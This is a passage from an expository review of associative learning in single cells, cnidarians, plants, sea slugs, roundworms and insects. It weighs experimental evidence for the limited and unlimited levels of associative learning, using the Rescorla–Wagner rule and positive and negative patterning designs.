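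The rule also accounts for contingency if the cage counts as a stimulus that is always present. Let p be the chance of a shock when the tone sounds and q the chance when it does not. Over many trials without the tone, the cage's strength settles around qλ. Over trials with the tone, the combined strength of cage and tone settles around pλ. The tone's own strength is therefore (p − q)λ, or ΔP times λ, so if shocks are as likely without the tone as with it, the tone ends with no strength. This derivation assumes that the animal learns at the same rate from shocks and from their absence. The rule also explains unpaired training. If shocks have given the cage a strength of 0.5, a tone without a shock produces an error of −0.5, and the tone's strength falls from 0 to −0.1.

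Blocking alone does not show that an animal is capable of unlimited associative learning. Bronfman and colleagues think that peripheral circuits, outside the brain's central processing, can produce blocking, and that even animals limited to simple reflexes must be able to block a conditioned response.

One known weakness of the rule is that it ignores the time between trials, so it predicts that ten rewards teach the same amount whether they come a minute or an hour apart. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, describes a study in *Nature Neuroscience* that contradicts this prediction. How much the animals learned depended on the time between rewards, not on the number of repetitions. If that result holds generally, αβ must grow with the time since the last reward, but the prediction error term, which explains blocking, could stay the same.

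### *Paramecium* and the baited wire

Claims that single cells can be conditioned go back more than a century. *Neurons Are All You Need* (Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues, 2026) cites six reports of associative learning in single-celled organisms, from Beatrice Gelber's in 1952 to one in 2026, and notes that some have met with scepticism.

*Paramecium* is a single-celled swimmer that eats bacteria, and Gelber asked whether it would learn to approach a wire that carried food. She lowered a clean wire into the culture and counted the cells that clung to it. During training, she swabbed the wire with bacteria on every third trial and left the baited wire in the culture for 15 seconds. She then tested with a clean wire again. More cells clung to it than before training, and more than in an untrained group. In a second experiment, cells repeatedly exposed to the wire without bacteria showed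 no such increase.

These controls show that the wire alone did not produce the change. Neither experiment had a group that got bacteria without the wire, and the psychologist Donald Jensen criticized her results on this point in 1957, arguing that training had changed the culture rather than the cells. Samples he took from near the wire after training contained many bacteria, while samples from further away did not, so the cells might have gathered where the food was.

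Gelber replied that she stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used bacterial concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. Jensen answered that her stirring was too gentle to disperse the bacteria. In 1958 the psychologists Katz and Deterline reproduced her effect, but it disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial and tested the cells again.

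Gershman and his co-authors argue that this result can count in Gelber's favour. Stirring spreads the bacteria everywhere, so food is no longer more common near the wire, and conditioned responses weaken when the US is as common without the CS as with it. This explanation is possible but strained. Rescorla's rats received extra shocks throughout their training, whereas these cells had only one short period of food without the wire, so they would have had to unlearn the whole session's training almost at once. Leftover bacteria explain the result more simply. In 1966 the psychologist James McConnell raised another possibility, that vigorous stirring itself might stop even well-trained cells from responding. Nobody had tested its effect on *Paramecium*.

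Gelber's later experiments are harder to explain by leftover food. Her cells did not approach the wire in the dark, though bacteria around it should have attracted them even without light. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* suggests that the cells may have been responding to light, perhaps to the wire's shadow or reflection. Cells trained with long gaps between trials still responded three hours later, while cells trained with short gaps did not. Many animals show the same advantage for spaced training.

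Gershman and his co-authors conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated conditioning, which seems too strong. She found a real effect, and the test in the dark counts against the simplest alternative, but a decisive test would have required moving trained cells into fresh fluid first. If they still clung to a clean wire there, the change would have to be in the cells.

A better case comes from a 1979 experiment by Todd Hennessey and colleagues. They paired vibrations from a loudspeaker with electric shocks, and *Paramecium* learned to avoid the vibration and remembered for 24 hours. Reviewers disagree about whether the controls ruled out pseudo-conditioning. According to *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, they did not, but Gershman argues in a later review, *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), that they did. According to the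 2021 reassessment, the control was Rescorla's truly random schedule, under which the cells did not learn to avoid the vibration. Cells on that schedule still get shocks, so they should also have avoided the vibration if shocks alone caused the response, which makes the pseudo-conditioning objection hard to defend. However, other experiments that used shock or heat on *Paramecium* gave inconsistent results, and one well-controlled study is weak evidence for a claim about all single cells.

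The evidence for learning about actions is weaker. *Paramecium* in a narrow upright tube gets faster at escaping through the bottom, as if it had learned that swimming down frees it from the tube. In 1994, Hinkle and Wood checked this in *Stentor* by also testing cells in tubes with the exit at the top. These cells still swam downward more often, although this did not help them escape, so the change in behaviour did not depend on what the action achieved.

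*Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, by De la Fuente and colleagues (2019), reported a different kind of test, with an electric field as the CS and an attractive peptide (a protein fragment) as the US. *Amoeba proteus* ordinarily crawls towards the negative electrode, and the experimenters put the peptide on the positive side. After training, many cells crawled towards the positive side in the field alone, and this behavior lasted 44 minutes on average. General excitement could make an amoeba crawl faster, but it would not obviously reverse its direction. The peptide might still have a lasting effect on the cell's steering, which could be checked by giving the peptide and the field at separate times.

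### A weak tap before a strong one

In 2026 Gershman's laboratory added a new case in a preprint by Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman, *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor, the team let a few dozen cells settle in dishes for several hours. A device then gave the dish a weak tap, which made only a modest share of cells contract, and a strong tap one second later. It repeated the pair every 45 seconds, the time *Stentor* takes to stretch out again. After about ten pairs, the cells contracted more readily at the weak tap, but this response gradually faded with further pairs.

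Conditioning would produce this rise if the weak tap had come to predict the strong one, but sensitization could produce it too. A strong tap may make a cell readier to contract at any touch, so the weak tap would evoke more contractions even if it predicted nothing. The later fall also fits this explanation, because in Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory habituation can overtake sensitization as a strong stimulus repeats.

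Association alone does not easily explain the whole curve either. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the associative strength of a CS rises and then levels off as long as the US keeps its effect. An associative explanation therefore needs a second process to account for the fall in the response. Either the strong tap would have to lose some of its power to drive learning, or habituation to the weak tap would eventually have to outweigh what the cell has learned.

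Changing the timing of the taps can distinguish the two accounts. In the paired procedure, each weak tap comes 44 seconds after the previous strong one. If leftover sensitization causes the rise, the sensitization must last at least that long, and a weak tap that comes sooner after a strong one should evoke at least as many contractions. If the cells have linked the taps, moving the weak tap away from the strong tap that follows it should eliminate the rise.

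Refractor's article mentions no unpaired group, and without one the rise and fall do not establish association. An unpaired group could receive the weak tap halfway between two strong ones, but the cycle would have to be slower, for example 90 seconds, because around 22 seconds after a strong tap many cells would still be contracted and could not contract again. The paired group would receive the weak tap one second before the strong tap on the same cycle.

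Another test is whether a model without association can reproduce the curve. Wallace Marshall reports in *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism* that his laboratory is probing its model of habituation in *Stentor* with sequences of strong and weak stimuli. If a model that stores nothing about the order of the taps produced the same rise and fall, the curve would not be evidence of conditioning.

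### Sea anemones and jellyfish

The two recent reports of conditioning in cnidarians, one in a sea anemone and one in a box jellyfish, both date from 2023.

The starlet sea anemone, *Nematostella vectensis*, has a nerve net but no brain. After repeated training with light (the CS) and an electric shock (the US) together, anemones contracted in response to the light alone, while those in the control conditions did not. A shock might make an anemone contract at almost anything, so the evidence for association is the difference between the groups, as with the fly larvae.

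The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* lives among mangrove roots and has to avoid them. It judges how close a root is partly by how dark the root looks against the water. Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put the jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes, where the grey stripes looked like distant roots. The animals bumped into the wall at first. Within seven and a half minutes, they were keeping about 50% further from the wall, touching it about half as often, and turning in time to avoid it about four times as often.

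Jellyfish in a uniformly grey tank also bumped into the wall but did not improve, which suggests that they needed to see the stripes to learn and that bumping alone did not make them more cautious. The team then removed the animals' visual centres, small structures that carry eyes and their own nerve cells, and showed the isolated centres moving grey bars. The centres did not respond to the light grey bars at first. After the team paired the bars with weak electric pulses that imitated a collision, the centres began to send the signals that make a jellyfish turn away.

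These experiments place some cnidarians on the second level, at least with one simple stimulus and one existing movement. Neither experiment required an animal to learn about a new compound stimulus, as the top level does. Cnidarians split from the line leading to insects and vertebrates before either had a centralized nervous system, so associative learning may be older than brains, or it may have evolved separately in the two lines.

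Conditioning can be hard to find even in animals that have brains. Planarian flatworms were famous subjects of learning experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, and McConnell reported conditioning in them. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes attempts to repeat such results, first with the historical pairing of light and shock, then with stimuli closer to what the worms meet in nature. In one test, 18 worms got weak ultraviolet light followed by shock over five blocks of training. Their responses changed by an average of −0.07 per block (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.08). Even at the top of that range, the gain between the first block and the last would be only about a third of a response. The result weakens the old claims that this kind of training works on planarians, though it does not show that they cannot be conditioned.

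### Peas in a maze

Pea seedlings grow towards light, and in 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues used this tendency to test whether a plant could learn a signal for light. They grew seedlings in the stem of a Y-shaped maze, so each plant eventually had to grow into one of the two arms. For three days, a fan blew from one arm before blue light came on. For some seedlings the light came from the same arm as the fan, and for others from the opposite arm. On the test day, trained plants got the fan without the light.

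About two thirds of the trained seedlings grew into the arm where the fan predicted light. All the control seedlings grew towards the place where light had last appeared. Using both arrangements was useful because a plant that merely grew towards or away from moving air would have chosen correctly in one arrangement and wrongly in the other.

Kasey Markel repeated the protocol with more plants in a study published in 2020. He analysed the outcome without knowing which plants had received which training, and found no sign that the fan steered the trained seedlings. Blinding matters here because someone has to judge which arm a small, bent shoot has entered.

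Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, a guide to testing unusual organisms, advises researchers to find out how effective the unconditioned stimulus is before they design a conditioning experiment. If the light in a particular set-up does not reliably make untrained peas bend, the fan predicts a stimulus that has little effect on them, and a negative result would be weak evidence about whether they can learn.

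Markel's larger, blinded experiment is stronger evidence than the small original on whether peas can learn by association. A replication would answer the objections on both sides if it first confirmed that light alone steers untrained seedlings and then ran the fan test blind.

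## Limited associative learning

Limited associative learning (LAL), the second level in Ginsburg and Jablonka's hierarchy, is associative learning restricted to simple signals and fixed responses. The signal is something like a touch or a single smell, and when several signals arrive together, the animal learns about each one separately. The response is a reflex or a stereotyped action, meaning a movement the animal already makes in a fixed form. For example, the sea slug *Aplysia* can learn that a touch predicts a shock, and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can learn that a smell predicts food. Ginsburg and Jablonka place both species at this level because the animals seem able to link little else. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness*, likewise define LAL as limited to stimuli and actions that are not compound.

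These restrictions keep the number of possible links small. For example, an animal that detects ten features, each either present or absent, can store only ten links with food if it learns about each feature separately. If it could learn about every combination as a whole, there would be 1,023 possible links, and more than a million with twenty features.

In their 2010 article *Experiencing*, Ginsburg and Jablonka treated associative learning in any animal with a highly interconnected central nervous system as a criterion for consciousness. They later separated limited from unlimited associative learning, and simple conditioning no longer met the criterion.

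### Strengthening a response that already exists

In eyelid conditioning, a light comes before a puff of air to the eye. A bright light makes most people blink a little even without training, and psychologists called this blink the alpha response. If pairing the light (the CS) with the puff (the US) only strengthens that blink, the result is alpha-conditioning, an increase in a response that the CS already evoked before training.

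The dog that drools at the sound of the drawer has learned something different, because the sound did not make it drool before. Bronfman and colleagues require this kind of novelty for unlimited associative learning, the top level of the hierarchy. They define a novel stimulus as one that neither triggers a reflex nor has any earlier link with an unconditioned stimulus (US) or past reinforcement. Their example is the sight of blue flowers with yellow spots, which produces no visible aversion in an untrained animal.

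Alpha-conditioning resembles sensitization because both strengthen an existing reaction. But alpha-conditioning depends on the pairing of stimuli, so experimenters need the same controls for it as for any other conditioning.

### Two touches on a sea slug

*Aplysia* is a popular subject for this work because it has few nerve cells, many of them large enough to identify individually. Carew, Walters and Kandel (1981), in *Classical conditioning in a simple withdrawal reflex in Aplysia californica*, paired a light touch to the siphon (the CS) with an electric shock to the tail (the US). The touch produced a weak withdrawal even in untrained slugs, so this is a case of alpha-conditioning.

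*A Cellular Mechanism of Classical Conditioning* (Hawkins, 1984) reviews that experiment and the ones that followed it. Slugs that were touched just before each shock began to withdraw much more strongly than slugs that received touch and shock unpaired, at random times, or one without the other. The paired group learned in fewer than 30 trials and remembered for at least several days.

A second design used differential training. The experimenters touched two places, the siphon and the mantle shelf (the sheet of tissue that covers the gill), and adjusted the touches until both produced about the same withdrawal. One group then got the shock just after the siphon touch, while the mantle touch came at other times. The other group had the reverse. After 15 trials, the slugs responded more to the paired touch than to the unpaired one, both 30 minutes and 24 hours later. The response to the unpaired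 touch had also grown a little, which the team attributed to sensitization. The difference between the two responses was significant after a single trial and grew with more trials.

The slugs learned best when the touch began half a second before the shock, and less well when it began one second before. They learned nothing at intervals of 2, 5 or 10 seconds, or when the shock came first. When touch and shock began together, they showed slight signs of learning, which could have been due to chance.

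Hawkins, Carew and Kandel (1986), in *Effects of interstimulus interval and contingency on classical conditioning*, also ran Rescorla's contingency test on the slugs. Slugs that got extra shocks between the pairings learned less, as his rats did. So learning in *Aplysia* depends on contingency as well as contiguity, even though it is limited associative learning.

### How the synapse registers a pairing

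The sensory neurones in the siphon and mantle connect directly to the motor neurones that pull in the gill and siphon. In sensitization, a shock to the tail strengthens all these connections. Conditioning adds a mechanism that favours the cells that have just been active, which Hawkins and his colleagues call activity-dependent facilitation:

1. A touch makes the sensory neurones from that patch of skin fire, and calcium enters them with each impulse.
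2. About half a second later, the shock releases serotonin onto the endings of all the sensory neurones, active or not.
3. In the neurones that have just fired, the calcium has primed adenylyl cyclase, the enzyme that makes cyclic AMP. The same dose of serotonin therefore produces more cyclic AMP there.
4. The extra cyclic AMP drives the later steps of sensitization further, so impulses in those neurones last longer and release more transmitter.
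5. The next touch on the same patch sends a larger signal to the motor neurones, and the slug withdraws harder.

The team tested this account in a nervous system removed from the slug with only the tail still attached. Instead of touching skin, they made single sensory neurones fire and measured the signal each produced in a motor neurone. In one example, the signal from a neurone that fired just before the tail shocks roughly doubled, while the signal from one that fired at other times shrank slightly. Across 33 experiments, signals from paired neurones grew significantly more than those from comparison neurones, 23 of which fired apart from the shocks and 10 of which did not fire during training. In 21 further experiments, impulses lengthened more in paired neurones than in unpaired ones. A puff of serotonin could replace the tail shock.

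Another possible explanation was that the shock strengthened the connection by making the motor neurone fire just after the sensory neurone. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when one cell helps to fire another. The team tested this by holding the motor neurone's voltage too low for it to fire, and the connection still strengthened. Making the motor neurone fire instead of giving a shock did not work as a US. These results rule out Hebb's rule as the whole explanation. However, Kandel's later review, *The molecular biology of memory*, also describes a contribution from the receiving cell, so the sensory ending is only part of the mechanism.

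Step 3 may explain the narrow time window, if the priming by calcium fades within a second or two. The effect of the extra shocks is harder to explain, because more shocks should mean more sensitization, and the slugs did not behave that way. Hawkins and Kandel suggested that repeated shocks wear out the shock pathway, so that the animal learns less from each pairing, and a simulation of this idea closely reproduced the slugs' results. However, several controls had suggested that the number and frequency of shocks were not responsible, and Hawkins himself doubted that the idea was the complete explanation.

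According to *A Cellular Mechanism of Classical Conditioning*, a single serotonin-releasing neurone that reached every sensory cell could in principle account for the results, because the sensory cells' own activity determines which connections change. This bears on when limited associative learning first appeared. Ginsburg and Jablonka tied it to a centralized nervous system and the first brain regions, but a mechanism this simple could plausibly operate in a nerve net, and the conditioned sea anemones suggest that something like it does.

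### Does the slug form any new link?

The experiments on the withdrawal reflex support Bronfman and colleagues' view that *Aplysia* only adjusts existing links and so fails their novelty condition. Before training, the touch already made the slug withdraw, and the sensory neurone was already connected to the motor neurone. Training strengthened that connection.

Sharov goes further and denies that the slug has learned at all. He calls the change plasticity because the slug memorizes no new sensory pattern and only adjusts one inborn association. His conclusion follows from his narrow definition of learning. But the slug's behaviour after training depends on which touch came before the shock, so its nervous system has recorded a relation between two events. This meets the definition of associative learning that experimenters use.

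A more serious difficulty is that mammals may also learn by changing existing connections. Hawkins argues that learning adjusts the strength of connections laid down during development. He cites recordings from vertebrate brains in which the conditioned stimulus produced activity in many areas, including motor areas, before any training. Conditioning then raised some of these responses above the threshold for behaviour.

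Suppose an animal reacts to a stimulus whenever the strength of the link between the stimulus and a response exceeds 0.5. If training raises the strength from 0.6 to 0.9, an existing reaction grows, which psychologists call alpha-conditioning. If training raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, the animal starts reacting to a stimulus that seemed neutral. The internal change could be of the same kind in both cases. Whether a simple stimulus was neutral before training may therefore indicate more about the initial strength of its link than about the type of learning.

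Conditioning in *Aplysia* can do more than strengthen one reflex. In work published in 1979 and 1981, Walters, Carew and Kandel used shrimp extract as the CS and a shock to the head as the US. The extract had little visible effect on untrained slugs, but after paired training, slugs defended themselves more vigorously when disturbed in its presence. Researchers later found that conditioning can also change the form of the siphon's movement, making it more like the movement the shock evokes. Researchers have also found second-order conditioning in the siphon reflex. *Gastropod Learning and Memory (Aplysia, Hermissenda, Lymnaea, and Others)* (2020) describes classical and operant conditioning of reflexes and of rhythmic and motivated behaviours across sea slugs and snails.

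The claim that *Aplysia* can only adjust links between stimuli that already trigger reflexes is therefore probably too strong. Placing *Aplysia* on the second level is safer, because shrimp extract is a simple signal and the slugs responded with defences they already had. None of these results shows a slug learning about a particular combination of features or putting together a new sequence of actions.

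### What a roundworm learns

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and eats bacteria. The usual form has 302 nerve cells, and most of the associations it is known to learn involve food.

Worms normally crawl towards salt. If they spend a few hours with salt but no food, they avoid salt afterwards, while worms that starved without salt, or had salt together with food, still approach it. They can also distinguish the sodium in salt from the chloride. In a 1997 experiment, worms exposed to one of the two with food and the other without food later preferred the one paired with food. This is differential conditioning, as with the two touches on the slug.

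Worms also learn about smells, approaching some more readily after meeting them with food and less readily after meeting them while starving. They come to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made them ill.

Temperature is a less clear case. On a surface that is warm at one end and cool at the other, worms raised with food at 20 °C crawl towards 20 °C, and those raised with food at 17 °C crawl towards 17 °C. After several hours of starvation at the familiar temperature, they stop seeking it and may avoid it. Part of this memory is not associative, because the main temperature-sensing neurones adjust to the surrounding temperature with or without food. The worm seems to learn by association whether to seek the remembered temperature. It can remember any temperature across a range of about ten degrees, so inborn links alone do not fix its goal, although the crawling that takes it there is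 inborn.

Bronfman and colleagues keep *C. elegans* off the top level because, they argue, there is no evidence that it learns about combinations as wholes, and none of these experiments addresses that reason. On their account, a worm that encounters a salt and an odour together with food links each of them to food but stores nothing about the pair. Refuting this would require showing that trained worms respond to a combination differently from the sum of its parts. Later demonstrations that worms learn to fear a single signal, the kind of learning that *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* reviews in worms, flies and sea slugs, would not show this.

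Bronfman and colleagues also doubt that the worms' conditioning is fully associative. They cite a review that found it only where the CS and the US were present at the same time, and suggest that it may be "conditional sensitization". They presumably mean that food or hunger changes the response to whatever the worm is sensing at that moment. But activity-dependent facilitation in *Aplysia* fits that description almost exactly, since serotonin strengthens every sensory connection, the active ones most. If conditional sensitization were not association, *Aplysia* would not belong in the second level either. It makes more sense to count both as associative learning, because in both the outcome depends on which events occurred together. The worms' need for overlap is still a limit, because it prevents them from linking events separated in time.

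### Telling its own movements from the world

An animal stimulates its own senses when it moves. A crawling worm feels the ground slide along its skin, and if it reacted to this as it does to an outside touch, it would keep interrupting its crawling. An animal that learns which events predict others also needs to distinguish sensations caused by its own movement from those caused by the outside world.

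Bronfman and colleagues describe a simple way in which nematodes and sea slugs cancel reflexes that their own movements would otherwise set off. When the nervous system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends an inhibitory copy, called an efference copy or corollary discharge, to the sensory neurones that the movement is about to stimulate.

Suppose crawling produces a touch signal of 1 and the reflex starts when the signal exceeds 0.5. During crawling, the copy subtracts 1, leaving a net signal of 0, and the worm does not react. If something pokes the worm while it crawls and adds another 1, the total is 2, the net signal is 1, and the worm reacts. The circuit separates self-caused touch from external touch by subtracting a fixed amount. It stores nothing about the body's shape or the position of its parts, so Bronfman and colleagues hold that it needs no model of the body.

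Subtracting a fixed amount works as long as each movement has much the same sensory effect every time, which is nearly true of stereotyped movements. It fails for an animal that combines movements freely. When an octopus reaches out an arm, what it feels depends on where the arm was, how far it had bent and what the other arms were doing, so no single amount would be right. Bronfman and colleagues argue that animals with complex and variable sequences of actions have to predict what they will feel from a proprioceptive model, a continually updated internal record of the body's position and movement.

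Some mechanisms may be more flexible than a fixed copy but much simpler than a model of the body. If crawling on gravel produced a signal of 1.6, subtracting the fixed copy would leave 0.6 and set off a false alarm. An animal could solve this by adjusting the amount it subtracts after each error, without keeping a record of its posture. The fixed-copy mechanism shows that an animal can tell self-caused touch from other touch without a model of its body, but not how flexible the animal can be before it needs one.

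### What would move an animal up

Birch and colleagues define the top level by several features together, so showing only one of them would not place an animal there. *Aplysia*, for example, shows second-order conditioning, but a slug can learn one simple signal through its link to another and still be limited to simple signals.

The most informative test for *C. elegans* uses compound stimuli. In one design that Bronfman and colleagues describe, stimulus A and stimulus B each come with something bad when presented alone, but with something good when presented together. An animal that adds up separate values cannot solve this, because two negative values never add up to a positive one. If A and B alone merely come without a reward, however, such an animal can pass. It could give each stimulus a value of 0.4 and respond only above 0.6, since the pair adds up to 0.8. The reverse arrangement,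 in which A and B each bring food but the pair does not, rules out this solution, because any animal that adds will respond to the pair at least as strongly as to either stimulus alone.

*Aplysia* would have to pass the same kind of test, for example by withdrawing from a rough touch combined with a certain taste but not from either alone. Learning a new sequence of movements as a whole would also count, if only one order of the movements was rewarded during training and the animal came to perform only that order.

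Failure to find such learning is strong evidence only if researchers have looked for it properly. Suppose someone gives *C. elegans* a 30% chance of being able to learn about compounds. If experimenters ran tests that would detect the ability 80% of the time and found nothing, that chance should fall to about 8%. If the work done so far would have detected it only 10% of the time, the chance should fall to about 28%. Unpublished failures complicate the estimate, because laboratories may have looked harder than the literature suggests.

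Research on cnidarians has shown that such an absence of evidence can be misleading. Before the two reports of 2023, a literature search that Bronfman and colleagues cite, backed by inquiries to leading researchers, had found no study demonstrating conditioning in the group.

Anatomy provides some independent evidence for classing *Aplysia* and nematodes as limited associative learners. Bronfman and colleagues report that the structures that integrate information in *Aplysia* seem unspecialized, and that nematodes show no sign of the brain structures they consider necessary for unlimited associative learning. The case is weaker for segmented worms, some of which have brain centres resembling those that handle compound patterns in insects. Among molluscs, Ginsburg and Jablonka already suspect that some land snails and slugs are capable of unlimited associative learning.

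## Unlimited associative learning

Unlimited associative learning (UAL) lacks the restrictions that seem to hold back *Aplysia* and *C. elegans*. Birch and colleagues define it by five features:

1. **Compound stimuli.** The CS can be a pattern of several features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell.
2. **Novel stimuli.** The CS can be something that triggers no reflex and that the animal has never linked with reward or punishment.
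3. **Second-order conditioning.** A learned signal can teach the animal about a further signal, or about an action.
4. **Trace conditioning.** The animal can learn even if the CS has ended before the US begins.
5. **Rewritable value.** When a good thing turns bad, or the reverse, the animal soon changes its behaviour.

Birch and colleagues expect the five to occur together, because they depend on overlapping mechanisms. But simpler processes can imitate each of them, so an experiment counts as evidence only if it rules those processes out.

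### What "unlimited" means

If stimuli vary in 30 features, each either present or absent, an animal that learns about the features one by one can form only 30 links with food. There are 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, possible combinations of one or more features, and an animal that learned one every second would need 34 years to learn them all. A summer worker bee lives for about six weeks, so it could learn about a third of one per cent of them.

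Birch and colleagues call this learning "unlimited" because, although the number of possible associations is finite, no real animal could form them all in its lifetime. They borrow the term from "unlimited heredity", the ability of systems like DNA to produce more variants than evolution could ever try out.

Unlimited associative learning can still be constrained. Bronfman and colleagues accept that a species' ancestry and way of life affect which compound stimuli it can easily associate with which outcomes. Rats, for example, readily learn to avoid a taste that came before an illness but are poor at learning to avoid a light that did. Such biases exclude some combinations, but billions of others may remain.

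The count also leaves out that an animal with 30 separate links will react to all billion combinations, since it can add up the values of whatever features are present. However, it cannot set its reaction to one combination without changing its reaction to others. For example, a bee that adds values and likes both blue and round shapes must like blue round things even more. The test for compound learning is therefore whether an animal can learn a reaction to a combination that differs from the sum of its reactions to the separate features.

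### Positive and negative patterning

Two designs, positive and negative patterning, could test *C. elegans* for compound learning. In the notation for these designs, a plus marks a stimulus that comes with the unconditioned stimulus, here food, and a minus marks one that comes without it. In positive patterning (A−, B−, AB+), food comes only when two stimuli, such as a light and a scent, are presented together. In negative patterning (A+, B+, AB−), food comes only when either stimulus is presented alone.

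An animal that only adds the values of features can pass the first test but not the second. Suppose it learns by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the light and the scent are equally noticeable, and the three kinds of trial are equally common. By symmetry, both features have the same value, v. In positive patterning, a trial with the light alone has an error of 0 − v, and a trial with both features has an error of 1 − 2v. The light's value stops changing on average when these errors cancel out, which happens when v = 1/3. The pair is then worth 2/3, so the animal expects food most when the light and scent come together. If it responds only to values above 1/2, it responds correctly on every trial.

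In negative patterning, the errors are 1 − v for A alone and 0 − 2v for the pair, and they also cancel out when v = 1/3. The pair again has a value of 2/3, although it is now the only stimulus that is never followed by food.

| Stimulus | Food in positive patterning | Value to an adding animal | Food in negative patterning | Value to an adding animal | Value with a cue for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
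| A alone | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B alone | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A and B together | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

Neither more training nor a different mix of trials helps. If AB trials are twice as common as each of the others, the values settle at 1/5 for each feature alone and 2/5 for AB, so AB still has the higher value. For AB to have a lower value than either feature alone, both features would need negative values, but each is followed by food when presented alone.

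The last column of the table shows one solution. If the animal treats the combination as an extra cue, present only when A and B occur together, it can give A and B a value of 1 each and the extra cue a value of −2. The pair is then worth 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Psychologists call this the unique cue theory. In configural theories, the animal instead stores the pair as a distinct pattern. Under either theory, the animal has learned something about the combination that it could not have worked out from the parts.

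Negative patterning is therefore much stronger evidence of configural learning than positive patterning. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* illustrates this with a simulated nerve network. The network is based on one of the bee's smell pathways and leaves out the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures that store memories and combine information from different senses. After training, it responded more to a rewarded mixture than to its unrewarded parts (positive patterning), but it could not learn to respond less to an unrewarded mixture than to its rewarded parts (negative patterning).

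An animal could also pass a negative patterning test just by adding its responses to the two scents, if mixing them made each smell less than half as strong. It would then respond less to the mixture than to either scent alone, as the test requires.

### Flies that change their answer

Deisig, Lachnit and colleagues (2001), in *Configural Olfactory Learning in Honeybees*, trained honey bees on positive and negative patterning problems with smells. Attempts with fruit flies failed for years, until Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020), in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, succeeded by training them for longer.

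The experiment used electric shock instead of food, so the plus sign here stands for shock. Groups of about 30 flies got odour A with shock, odour B with shock, and the mixture without shock, each for one minute. The flies then had a minute to choose between the mixture in one arm of a T-shaped maze and one of the single odours in the other. Flies that had solved the problem should have gone to the mixture.

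Untrained flies dislike both odours and dislike the mixture more, which would bias the results. Durrieu and colleagues therefore subtracted an unpaired group's score from the trained group's score.

After one round of training, the flies wrongly went towards the single odours, which had come with shock, and avoided the mixture. After five rounds, they preferred the mixture. Each result is based on 36 comparisons between a trained and an unpaired group, and the preference after five rounds is far too large to be due to chance. With a different pair of odours, flies had no clear preference after one round and again preferred the mixture after five.

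The early mistake helps to rule out the possibility that mixing only made each odour fainter, since the mixture should then have seemed the safer choice from the first round on.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces the same reversal when it includes a cue for the combination. The table below uses a learning rate (αβ) of 0.3 and updates the values at the end of each round. The numbers are the strength of the expected shock, so a fly should choose the option with the lower number.

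| Rounds of training | Single odour | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

In the first round the flies do not yet expect a shock from the mixture, so they learn nothing when none comes. The extra cue acquires its negative value only once they expect a shock from the mixture and do not receive it. The rate of 0.3 is only an illustration, and other rates would move the reversal earlier or later.

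Durrieu and colleagues also let trained flies choose between the mixture and a new odour. The flies preferred the new odour even after five rounds, although they avoided the mixture less than after one round. The table shows the same pattern, with the mixture still at 0.38 after five rounds, down from 0.60. The flies evidently did not come to treat the mixture as an entirely new smell.

Bronfman and colleagues describe a compound as something an animal learns only as a whole and not feature by feature. Read strictly, the flies do not meet this definition, but that reading seems too demanding, because their final choice depended on the combination in a way that no sum of the parts could explain.

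In another of the team's tests, flies learned that odour A came with shock and that A mixed with B did not. A fly can solve this by giving A a value of 1 and B a value of −1 and adding them, so success does not prove that it learned about the compound itself.

### Bees, lights and scents

In *Bimodal Patterning Discrimination in Harnessed Honey Bees*, Mansur, Rodrigues and Mota (2018) combined sight and smell. They held each bee in a tube with a coloured screen beside its right eye and blew a scent at its antennae. Each bee got ten trials with the light, ten with the scent and ten with both, in a mixed order. On rewarded trials, sugar water came four seconds after the stimulus began, and they recorded whether the bee stuck out its tongue before then.

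When trials were eight minutes apart, bees as a group solved both positive and negative patterning and still remembered the solutions an hour later. When trials were three minutes apart, they solved only positive patterning. Researchers who had used only the shorter gap might have concluded that bees cannot do negative patterning with a light and a scent.

Individual bees differed widely, which the group average does not show. In the memory test after negative patterning, only 22 of 90 bees responded to the light and to the scent but not to both together. Another 40 responded to everything or to nothing. The rest made other errors, such as responding only to the scent.

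If each bee had had a 50% chance of responding to each stimulus, about 11 of the 90 would have given the right set of answers, so some of the 22 may have been lucky. But these bees had already learned to tell the pair from its parts during training, which luck in a single later test would not explain. Honey bees can probably solve the problem, but many individuals do not, at least while strapped in a tube.

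The results for positive patterning were almost the same, with 24 of 90 bees fully correct. Harnessed bees usually do much better at learning about single smells, with a success rate of around 80%. Mansur and colleagues therefore suggest that bees also solve positive patterning in the difficult, configural way, even though adding would be enough.

Research on the mushroom bodies supports this. Devaud, Papouin and colleagues (2015), in *Neural substrate for higher-order learning in an insect*, blocked activity there with a drug. The bees could still learn that one odour brought sugar and another did not, but they could solve neither patterning problem. An adding mechanism outside the mushroom bodies should have handled positive patterning, as it did in the simulated network. So positive patterning in bees may well depend on configural learning, though success at the task alone could not have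 suggested this.

Other insects have passed only the weaker test so far. *Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres* reports that two species of tropical butterfly learned positive patterning with coloured artificial feeders. Positive patterning is compatible with configural learning but does not require it.

### Stimuli that mean nothing at first

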